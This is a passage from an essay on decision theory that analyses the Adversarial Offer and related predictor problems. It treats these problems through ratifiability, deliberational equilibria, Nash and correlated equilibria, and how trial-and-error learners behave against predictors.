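| Only the tie-break | −$0.25 | $0.50 | $0.50, by tossing |
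| Both | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | $0, by declining |

In the third row, a plain causal theorist with even credences is indifferent between the tie-break and the coin. He may gain $0.50 or lose $0.25, depending on which he uses.

Neal's treatment of two-stage Newcomb problems suggests that the first two rows are inconsistent with the rules of the offer. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller predicted a purchase. Let p be his credence that she predicted B1, and q his credence that he will take it. If the way he ends up choosing is independent of her prediction, she is right with probability

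pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

At the tie, p is 0.5, so this comes to 0.5 whatever q is. A buyer who breaks ties independently of the prediction can't also believe that the predictor is right about him 75% of the time. Neal uses similar reasoning to argue that one version of the two-stage problem is impossible if participants' vacillation makes them unpredictable.

For the Adversarial Offer, the argument shows only that if nobody can foresee the buyer's tie-break, he isn't really facing this offer. It doesn't show that nobody can foresee it. Neal himself describes a way of choosing that seems random only to the person using it, such as taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Few people know this sum without working it out, but a seller who had the buyer's number and knew that he used this trick could work it out the day before.

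### Sellers who punish randomizing

When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. But the seller has a motive for such a restriction, because a customer who chooses by flipping an unpredictable coin costs her $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe three ways she might respond.

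One option for the seller is to leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomize. She may be unable to foresee the coin's outcome, but she should be able to foresee the decision to toss it as easily as any other decision. A ratificationist who relied on the coin then has no ratifiable option left, because if he supposes that he tosses it, he expects both boxes to be empty and would rather decline.

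But it doesn't reliably exploit a plain causal theorist. The proof that he buys a box requires him to be sure that at least one is full. If he suspects the seller expected him to toss, he may think each box has less than a one in three chance of holding $3, and he will then decline.

What a buyer who deliberates to equilibrium does is more complicated. Suppose the seller is never wrong. Let b be his total credence that he will buy a box outright, t his credence that he will toss the coin and d his credence that he will decline. At equilibrium, he must divide b equally between the boxes, since otherwise the one he was less likely to take would look better. Each box is full if she predicted that he would buy the other one or decline, so

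P(a given box is full) = b/2 + d

Buying either box is therefore worth 3(b/2 + d) − 1 dollars. Tossing is worth the same, because the coin picks one of two boxes with the same expected value. Declining is worth $0.

If buying is worth more than $0, the buyer can't keep any credence in declining, so d is 0 and the value of buying is 1.5b − 1. This is positive when b is above two thirds. If buying is worth exactly $0, all four options tie, which happens when b = 2/3 − 2d and t = 1/3 + d, for any d from 0 to 1/3. Buying can't be worth less than $0 at equilibrium, because he would then be certain to decline, and both boxes would be full. There are infinitely many equilibria, including these:

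| Credence in buying outright | Credence in tossing | Credence in declining | Value of buying or tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | $0.20 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | $0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | $0 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | $0 |

Arntzenius's rule selects the top row, where the buyer is undecided between the boxes and certain that he won't toss or decline. The buyer calculates that this is worth $0.50. But a seller who is never wrong also foresees how he will break the tie, so the buyer pays $1 for an empty box every time. If she could foresee everything except the tie-break, he would gain $0.50 on average.

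In the last two rows, declining ties for best. On Joyce's view, a buyer who reaches either row may choose any of the tied options, so he may keep his dollar. If he instead chooses each option with the probability he assigns to it, he loses at least $0.67 on average, because he declines no more than a third of the time.

The seller's second answer is to watch the buyer and empty the boxes if she sees him randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine her seeing him pull out a coin, or detecting the brain activity of someone thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Neal suggests that randomizing in one's head might produce brain waves that an EEG could pick up, though he thinks this is probably false.

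This answer restores the loss. The toss now causes the boxes to be empty, so under causal decision theory the buyer counts the punishment whatever he thinks the seller predicted. Tossing is worth about −$1, so he won't do it. If he doesn't toss, at least one box is full, as in the original offer, so he buys one outright and loses $0.25 on average.

She doesn't even have to be good at spotting coins. If she catches a toss with probability c, then at even credences the toss is worth

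1.5(1 − c) − 1 = 0.5 − 1.5c dollars

If the buyer has a 1% chance of being caught using the coin, using it is worth $0.485, while buying a box outright is still worth $0.50. Any small cost breaks the tie, as in Halpern's example, where the coin is slightly tiring to use. But to make money, the seller must still foresee how the buyer chooses when he doesn't use the coin.

Her third answer is to go back to leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, but to raise the prize when the buyer is suspicious. Let e be his credence that both boxes are empty. Otherwise at least one is full, so the better box is full with probability at least (1 − e)/2, and he is sure to want it if the prize is above 2/(1 − e) dollars. She profits if the prize is below 1/(1 − a) dollars, where a is now the probability that the box he gets is empty. Some prize meets both conditions only if a is greater than (1 + e)/2.

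| Buyer's credence that both boxes are empty | Prize that guarantees a sale | Chance of an empty box she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above $2.00 | above 50% |
| 0.2 | above $2.50 | above 60% |
| 0.4 | above $3.33 | above 70% |
| 0.6 | above $5.00 | above 80% |

Oesterheld and Conitzer present this as a way to exploit every causal decision theorist without watching him. It works on a moderately suspicious buyer. With e at 0.4 and a at 0.75, a prize of $3.50 makes him pay for a box and lose about $0.13 on average. With e at 0.6, the same seller would need a prize above $5 to guarantee a sale, and would lose money on it. A seller who is never wrong can always find a prize that guarantees a profitable sale, unless the buyer is certain that both boxes are empty. In every case, the seller has to know how suspicious the buyer is as well as what he will do.

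### Predictors who react abruptly

The seller who punishes a predicted toss treats a buyer who is certain to take B1 very differently from one whose device picks B1 99% of the time. Arntzenius's proof that an equilibrium always exists doesn't allow a predictor to react to the agent's credences in this way. His example is a predictor who pays a large sum if the agent's final credences in his acts are not all 0 or 1, and nothing if they are. Arntzenius argues that no such predictor could exist, because the laws of our world are very plausibly continuous, and under such laws a physical system can't respond to an arbitrarily small difference with a jump.

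If he is right, Death's sister's chance of striking would have to rise continuously with the agent's uncertainty, even if steeply, so she couldn't kill everyone who is even slightly unsure and spare everyone who is certain.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a more practical reason to expect gradual responses. Even a predictor who has an agent's source code may be unable to read off the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it acts, and may have to estimate it by running the program repeatedly. Her response then varies continuously with the policy. They study agents that learn by trial and error in settings where the payoffs depend on the policy as well as the act. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the payoffs change continuously with the policy, and note that one may not exist otherwise.

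We can apply this to a seller who punishes randomizing. Suppose she runs an exact copy of the buyer twice, but can't foresee the random draw that determines his real choice. If both runs end the same way, she fills the boxes as in the original offer. If they differ, she leaves both empty. Let the buyer decline with probability d and otherwise take either box with equal probability. Then

P(a given box is full) = ((1 − d)/2)² + d²

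This equals one third when d is about 0.527. Each box is then worth $0, the same as declining, so the policy is ratifiable. It also earns $0 on average, so the seller makes no profit from a buyer who follows it.

With more runs, she comes closer to punishing any randomness, and the ratifiable policy gets closer to always declining. To follow that policy, the buyer must decline about 89.6% of the time with 10 runs and about 98.9% with 100. The buyer's valuation of the boxes also becomes very sensitive to how often the buyer declines. With 100 runs, a buyer who declines 95% of the time values each box at −$0.98, while one who always declines values each at $2.

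Continuity therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but perhaps no real agent could hold it. Bell and colleagues also show that some agents can't settle on a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, only an even mixture is ratifiable, and a learner that nearly always takes whichever act currently looks best never mixes evenly.

Continuity also doesn't answer Schwarz's objection about foreseen tie-breaks. Death can respond to the man's act without reacting abruptly to his credences. The equilibrium disappears because Schwarz puts a lower value on being undecided, and Arntzenius's point about physics doesn't affect that value.

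### How predictable people are

A defender of causal decision theory can still reply, as Lu does, that a rational buyer doesn't lose because the way he breaks ties is unpredictable. But a buyer who always breaks ties alphabetically is predictable and still follows causal decision theory, so the defender must add unpredictability as a further requirement of rationality. The requirement would have to be strict, since the seller can profit by predicting even slightly better than chance.

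Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program as evidence that people fall short of this. Its reported record by October 2020 works out to winning about 62% of the rounds that weren't drawn. If a seller could predict a buyer's choice of box correctly 62% of the time, she would lose about $0.14 per sale with the original $3 prize but make about $0.13 with a prize of $2.30.

The comparison is generous to the seller, because the program plays one opponent many times and draws on that person's earlier moves as well as data from other players. The seller makes a single offer to someone she may never have met. The program's record also doesn't show how people choose after concluding that their options are equally good.

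More recent work also finds that people are bad at being random. Moerel et al. (2025), in *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, recorded the brain activity of 62 people playing in pairs. Unpredictable play is the best strategy, but the players' choices were biased, and their EEG recordings contained information about their decisions. Only the losers' recordings contained information about earlier rounds, which the researchers suggest may have hurt their play. This is evidence against the idea that people can be unpredictable whenever they want to be, though the seller's customer has no earlier rounds to be distracted by.

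*Predicting rock–paper–scissors choices based on single-trial EEG signals* used recordings from 40 people, who each played 330 rounds against a computer, to try to predict individual choices. This is closer to what the seller needs than the general tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk, that earlier EEG studies had mostly predicted. But a signal recorded during the game is more useful to a seller who watches the buyer choose than to one who filled the boxes the day before.

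A seller without brain scans could sort her customers into groups. Neal thinks a predictor could do this in Newcomb's problem, because almost any trait or habit differs somewhat between groups. He treats it as an empirical question whether the differences would be large enough in the two-stage version, where some participants keep changing their minds. The seller needs only a small difference. If 55% of one group take B1 and 55% of another take B2, she can fill the less popular box for each group and be right 55% of the time. With a prize of $2.10, that is accurate enough for her to make a profit.

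But the seller must keep her records secret. Neal makes a similar point about a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can tell that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Likewise, if the buyer learned that people in his group usually take B1, he would know that the seller had filled B2. He would then buy B2 and make $1.10.

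## Deliberation as play of a mixed strategy in a game

A buyer who learned which box people like him usually buy would buy the other one. The seller might foresee this, and the buyer might foresee that she would. Game theory, which studies choices in which each person's result depends on what the others do, has a standard way to end this regress. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that games don't need a new decision theory, because each player should still maximize expected utility. If the seller is a player too, the buyer's even credences between B1 and B2 match his half of the standard solution, but in that solution the buyer makes money.

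### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

*On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) uses a game in which Ann and Bob each put a coin on the table, heads or tails up. Ann wins both coins if they match, and Bob wins both if they don't. Choosing heads or tails outright is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a probability. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

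No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in this game, because the loser would rather have turned the other side up. If both players toss their coins, neither can gain by doing anything else. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

### The seller as a player

The Adversarial Offer becomes a game if we keep the rule for filling the boxes and give the seller a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Neither player sees the other's choice. Each cell lists the buyer's result, then the seller's reward.

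| | Seller predicts B1 | Seller predicts B2 | Seller predicts decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1, 1 | $2, 0 | $2, 0 |
| Buy B2 | $2, 0 | −$1, 1 | $2, 0 |
| Decline | $0, 0 | $0, 0 | $0, 1 |

Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that she predicts B1 and B2. B1 is worth 2 − 3s₁ dollars to him, and B2 is worth 2 − 3s₂. Since s₁ and s₂ sum to at most 1, at least one box is worth $0.50 or more, so he never declines, and she therefore never predicts that he will. If he took B1 more often than B2, she would always predict B1, and he would do better by always taking B2. The same argument rules out favouring B2. So he must take each box half the time, and he is willing to do so only if she predicts each half the time. This is the game's only equilibrium, and it gives him $0.50 on average.

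The seller is right only half the time. She collects $1 per sale and pays out an average of $1.50, so she loses an average of $0.50. She couldn't avoid a loss by trying to maximize profit instead of accuracy. A buyer who tosses a fair coin gains an average of $0.50 if the seller predicted either box and $2 if the seller predicted a refusal, so a seller who expected to face such a buyer wouldn't make the offer.

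Now suppose the seller cares about money and can fill the boxes however she likes. Leaving a box empty saves her $3 if the buyer chooses it and costs her nothing if he doesn't. If there were any chance that he would buy B1, she would leave it empty, and he would then do better not to buy it. The same goes for B2, so he declines in every equilibrium. Declining is his best choice as long as neither box has more than a one in three chance of holding $3.

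The seller's profit therefore depends on the buyer being sure that she follows the filling rule. Otherwise, he has no reason to think either box is worth $1. She also needs to predict him better than a player in an ordinary game can. In any Nash equilibrium, the buyer does at least as well as he would by declining, so he can't lose money on average.

### When deliberation leads to a Nash equilibrium

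Arntzenius wanted his theory of deliberation to explain why rational players would end up in a Nash equilibrium. Each player treats the other players' acts as states of the world and deliberates as before. The players' final credences don't always form a Nash equilibrium, but Skyrms showed that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide on three assumptions:

- All players start with the same credences about what everyone will do.
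- Each player knows the others' rules for revising credences, and uses those rules to update his own credences about their acts.
- On the starting credences, the players' acts are uncorrelated, so one player's act is no evidence about another's.

The first two assumptions ensure that your credences about my act always match mine. When deliberation comes to rest, none of my acts is worth more than my status quo, given our shared credences about you. If we read the credences about each of us as a mixed strategy, then each strategy is a best reply to the other, so the two form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at a Nash equilibrium no act is worth more than the status quo, so a rule that seeks the good leaves everyone's credences unchanged.

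The theorem identifies where deliberation can stop but doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the buyer and seller both use the Nash rule from earlier with k = 1, and both ignore the possibility of declining. The shared credences start at 60% that he will buy B1 and 50% that she will predict it. The first falls to about 32% after five rounds, then rises to about 72% after nine. When the buyer deliberated alone, his credences settled because any change in his credences about his act immediately changed his credences about the boxes, whereas here her prediction responds a round later.

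Arntzenius admits that the assumptions are strong. He also points out that under these assumptions it doesn't matter whether the players are causal or evidential theorists, because neither player's act is evidence about the other's.

### A seller who is right too often

The last assumption fails if the buyer believes the seller is right 75% of the time. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box and she is equally likely to have predicted either. If the act and prediction are uncorrelated, he must expect her to be right only half the time.

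| | Uncorrelated | Seller right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| He buys B1, she predicted B1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| He buys B1, she predicted B2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| He buys B2, she predicted B1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| He buys B2, she predicted B2 | 25% | 37.5% |

In both columns, each box has a 50% chance of being full, so its causal expected utility is $0.50. But the agent's average result is $0.50 in the first column and −$0.25 in the second.

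Even the match between his credences and the Nash probabilities depends on the boxes being alike. It fails if B1 contains a bonus that he gets whatever she predicted.

| Bonus in B1 | Deliberator's credence that he will buy B1, against a 75% seller | Nash equilibrium: chance that he buys B1 | Nash equilibrium: chance that she predicts B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $0.01 | 50.3% | 50% | 50.2% |
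| $1.00 | 83.3% | 50% | 66.7% |
| $1.50 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

In the game, the buyer's probabilities must leave the predictor with no better prediction to make. The bonus doesn't affect her reward, so he still buys each box half the time, and only her predictions shift. The deliberator, by contrast, has no separate credence about her strategy, so he can become more confident that she predicted B1 only by becoming more confident that he will buy it.

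Harper overlooks this difference in a version of Death in Damascus. Dying is worth −100 to the man, surviving is worth 0, and staying in Damascus adds 5 either way. Harper says the man's deliberation still gets stuck at even odds, but if Death predicts almost perfectly, the two cities are equally good when the man is 52.5% confident that he will stay. Harper is right that an even mixture is the safest, since it guarantees an expected utility of −47.5 whatever Death does.

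### Correlated equilibrium

Game theorists have a wider notion of equilibrium that allows the players' acts to be correlated. A referee draws one act for each player from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only his or her own act. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Zollman also defines it without a referee, as a situation in which each player has a correct conjecture about everyone's strategies, including his own, and chooses a best response. If the conjectures must also treat the players' acts as independent, this becomes the definition of Nash equilibrium.

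Correlation can help players who want to coordinate. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. If they choose between *a* and *b* by tossing a coin they both see, each gets 1.5 on average. They don't get that amount in any of the game's three Nash equilibria.

The buyer and the 75% seller are not in a correlated equilibrium, because if the referee told the buyer to buy B1, he would infer that the seller had probably predicted B1, and he would buy B2 instead.

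No other correlation helps the seller either. He never obeys an instruction to decline, since some box is always worth at least $0.50, and so she never obeys an instruction to predict that he will. That leaves four combinations. Let w be the chance that he buys B1 and she predicts B1, x that he buys B1 and she predicts B2, y that he buys B2 and she predicts B1, and z that he buys B2 and she predicts B2. He obeys only if x ≥ w and y ≥ z. She obeys only if w ≥ y and z ≥ x. Together these give

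x ≥ w ≥ y ≥ z ≥ x

so all four are equal to 25%. The only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, in which she is right half the time.

The buyer's part of this definition is the same as the ratifiability test. When the referee tells him to buy B1, he obeys only if B1 looks best supposing he buys it. If the seller predicts correctly 75% of the time, every purchase fails this test, so the correlation that lets her profit also rules out an equilibrium.

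### What the probabilities describe

The buyer's even mixture could be a coin toss, or it could be his uncertainty about what he will do, as Arntzenius proposes. Zollman counts someone as mixing if she chooses to be less certain about her own act than she could be. Julie, who hasn't yet thought about tomorrow's lunch, isn't mixing, but she would be mixing if she were still uncertain after deliberating.

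Joyce describes a third reading, due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which the probabilities represent the other player's beliefs. The buyer may know exactly which box he will take, because the equilibrium requires only that the seller consider both equally likely.

One example is Zollman's simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. One player's card is face up and the other's is hidden. Each card has a number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Both players put in $1, and the player with the hidden card may then bet $2 more. If the face-up card is 0.6 and his own is lower, he should bluff one third of the time. He doesn't need dice for this, since he can bluff whenever his card is below 0.2. He follows a fixed rule and knows what he will do, but his opponent can't tell a bluff from a good hand.

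John Harsanyi proved a more general result, which we can illustrate with the boxes. Suppose the buyer slightly prefers the colour of one box, and the seller has no idea which. He then has a reason to take that box and doesn't need to randomize, but she thinks he is equally likely to take either. If she also has a slight private preference between predictions, each can act on a definite preference while appearing random to the other. As these preferences shrink, their behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium.

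Zollman concludes that mixing in such games is useful because it makes someone else uncertain. If the man in Damascus could go to Aleppo for certain without Death foreseeing it, this would be as good as tossing a coin. Likewise, the buyer gains $0.50 on average if the seller can't tell which box he will take, even if he knows himself. If she knows how he breaks ties, his credences can be in equilibrium on Arntzenius's reading while hers are far from the even credences that Aumann's reading requires.

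Expected utility theory also gives a player no positive reason to play his part in a mixed equilibrium, since every act in the mixture is equally good against the other player's strategy. Zollman suggests safety may be a reason when the opponent thinks or learns faster than the player. The professional poker player Annie Duke found that Erik Seidel, who knew her well, adapted to each change in her play faster than she could adapt to his. She switched to a strategy that limited her worst expected loss and beat him.

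### Causal reasoning in games

According to Harper, game theory already relies on causal decision theory. In the kind of game he considers, each player chooses independently, so nothing you do can change the other player's choice. But you may still think that your choice is evidence about it, perhaps because you expect the other player to work out what you will do and respond as well as possible. He gives this example, with your payoff first:

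| | Other player chooses B1 | Other player chooses B2 |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| You choose A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

If you are sure that the other player will make the best response to your choice, you expect 3 from A1 and 2 from A2, so evidential decision theory recommends A1. Causal decision theory recommends A2, because its payoff is higher whatever the other player does. The game's only Nash equilibrium is A2 with B2, so causal decision theory gives the standard answer.

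On Harper's account, a player uses two kinds of supposition. He first supposes that he chooses A1 and infers that the other player will choose B1. He then holds B1 fixed and finds that A2 would have given him a payoff of 10, so A1 isn't stable. The test for ratifiability works the same way.

Robert Stalnaker, who proposed a causal version of expected utility in a 1972 letter, aims in *Knowledge, belief and counterfactual reasoning in games* (2016) to clarify how players reason about what would happen if they acted differently, and how theorists reason about the players. These two kinds of reasoning are easy to confuse in the seller's game. An onlooker who supposes that the buyer took B2 instead of B1 may conclude that the seller would have predicted B2, but a buyer deciding whether to switch has to hold the prediction fixed.

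Harper thinks unstable choices no longer look like a defect in causal decision theory once we see them as ordinary non-equilibrium strategies. His reply to a case from Reed Richter depends on what the other player can match. In the case, two partners each choose A1 or A2. They get 10 each if both choose A1, 100 each if they choose differently, and lose 1,000 each if both choose A2. You expect your partner to choose as you do. Richter thinks A1 is clearly the right choice, but it is unstable, because you would get 100 from A2 if your partner took A1. Deliberation settles when you are about 92.4% confident that you will choose A1, and Harper recommends the corresponding mixture of A1 and A2.

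He assumes that your partner will use the same probabilities but a separate chance device, which makes the mixture worth about 16.8. If your partner's act always matched yours, the mixture would be worth about −66.4, and A1 would be much better. The seller's customer is in the same position, since a mixture that works well against someone who knows only its probabilities can fail badly against someone who also knows its result.

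### Predictors with aims of their own

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, treats a predictor as a rational player to test a common argument for evidential decision theory, that its followers end up richer. In the paper's game, only the chooser sees how a fair coin lands. The chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the chooser would announce after each result. The chooser's payoffs are as follows.

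| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces "Up". After tails, the result depends on what the demon expected:

- If the demon expected "Up" after tails too, hearing "Up" tells it nothing and hearing "Down" surprises it. It guesses at random either way, so "Up" is worth 34 and "Down" 22.
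- If the demon expected "Down" after tails, it takes "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails. "Up" is then worth 40 and "Down" 44.

An evidential theorist compares the two cases where the demon predicts correctly, 34 and 44, and announces "Down". This reveals the coin each time, for an average of 42. Gallow's pairwise comparison favours "Up", because 34 + 40 exceeds 22 + 44. The demon then has to guess at random, and the average is 127.

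Not every causal theorist wins, though. Weatherson groups Arntzenius with those who would announce "Down" and says Joyce's answer depends on what the chooser initially expects to do.

The high average comes mostly from the prize of 400, which the chooser can win only after heads. If that prize were below 60, the evidential theorist would do better on average, although the theories disagree only about what to do after tails. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently argue for their view from average winnings. That weakens one argument for declining the seller's offer. But the evidential theorist in this game only wins less than she could have, whereas the seller's customer takes a loss he could have avoided for free. Gallow's theory, which does best in this game, tells the customer to buy.

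Because Weatherson gives the predictor aims and beliefs, he can work out what the demon does after a mistaken prediction, while the original Adversarial Offer needed an assumption about the seller's errors. The forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* likewise argues that decision theory shades into game theory when predictors make counterfactual predictions. But aims alone don't explain why a predictor is accurate. Weatherson stipulates that the demon can foresee the chooser's plan. A seller whose only aim is to be right, and who lacks that ability, is right half the time.

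### Learning against a predictor

Bell and colleagues (2021) studied trial-and-error learners that don't reason about the predictor. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Driving carefully may be safer on any one day, but if other drivers know that the car always drives carefully, they will cut in front of it. The car's results therefore depend on its policy as well as on what it does that day.

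The learners estimate the value of each act from past results and increasingly favour the acts that look best. The main theorem applies when a learner eventually almost always takes acts with the highest estimated values, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Any policy it settles on is then ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is best given how the environment responds to that policy. If another act were better, its estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would change its policy.

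A learner may be unable to settle on the policy that earns the most. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold 10 and the other box holds 5. Always taking one box earns 10 a round, and always taking both earns 5. Taking both is the only ratifiable choice, so a learner that keeps trying both acts can't settle on taking one box. A learner that stops experimenting can settle on one box, because it may never discover that taking both would earn more.

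The result for the seller's boxes depends on what the seller responds to. In the original offer, she is right 75% of the time about each act. Bell and colleagues note that when a predictor has a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. The learner finds that buying either box loses $0.25 on average and learns to decline.

Suppose instead that the seller knows the learner's policy and draws her prediction from it at random. The only ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time, for an average of $0.50. But a learner that nearly always takes the act with the best average result so far can't follow that policy. While it usually declines, both boxes are usually full, so an occasional trial of B1 gains about $2. If this raises B1's average above $0, the learner starts buying B1 regularly, finds it empty and loses about $1 each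 time. Two losses cancel the gain from one trial. Purchases become rarer as trials do, and the learner ends up declining almost every time, although its policy never settles.

The experiments used simple problems with one situation to learn about. In one version of Death in Damascus, meeting Death is worth 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo, and escaping is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners chose at random but increasingly favoured the better act. The experiments varied how quickly this randomness faded, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each setting. The learners reliably reached the ratifiable policy if the randomness faded slowly enough.

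In the other experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the learner. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues show five runs for each of two kinds of learner. One kind nearly always took the move that looked best, and its runs swung between moves for longer and longer periods. The researchers conjecture that neither kind settles down in this game, but they couldn't prove it.

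They suggest that a learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts, though they don't know how practical this would be. Such a learner could earn more than $0.50 a round against the seller who draws her prediction from the policy. If it bought B1, bought B2 and declined one third of the time each, every box would be full two thirds of the time. Each purchase would gain $1 on average, and since the learner would buy in two thirds of rounds, it would earn about $0.67 a round. This policy isn't ratifiable, because buying always looks $1 better than declining, but the boxes are full that often only because the learner sometimes declines.
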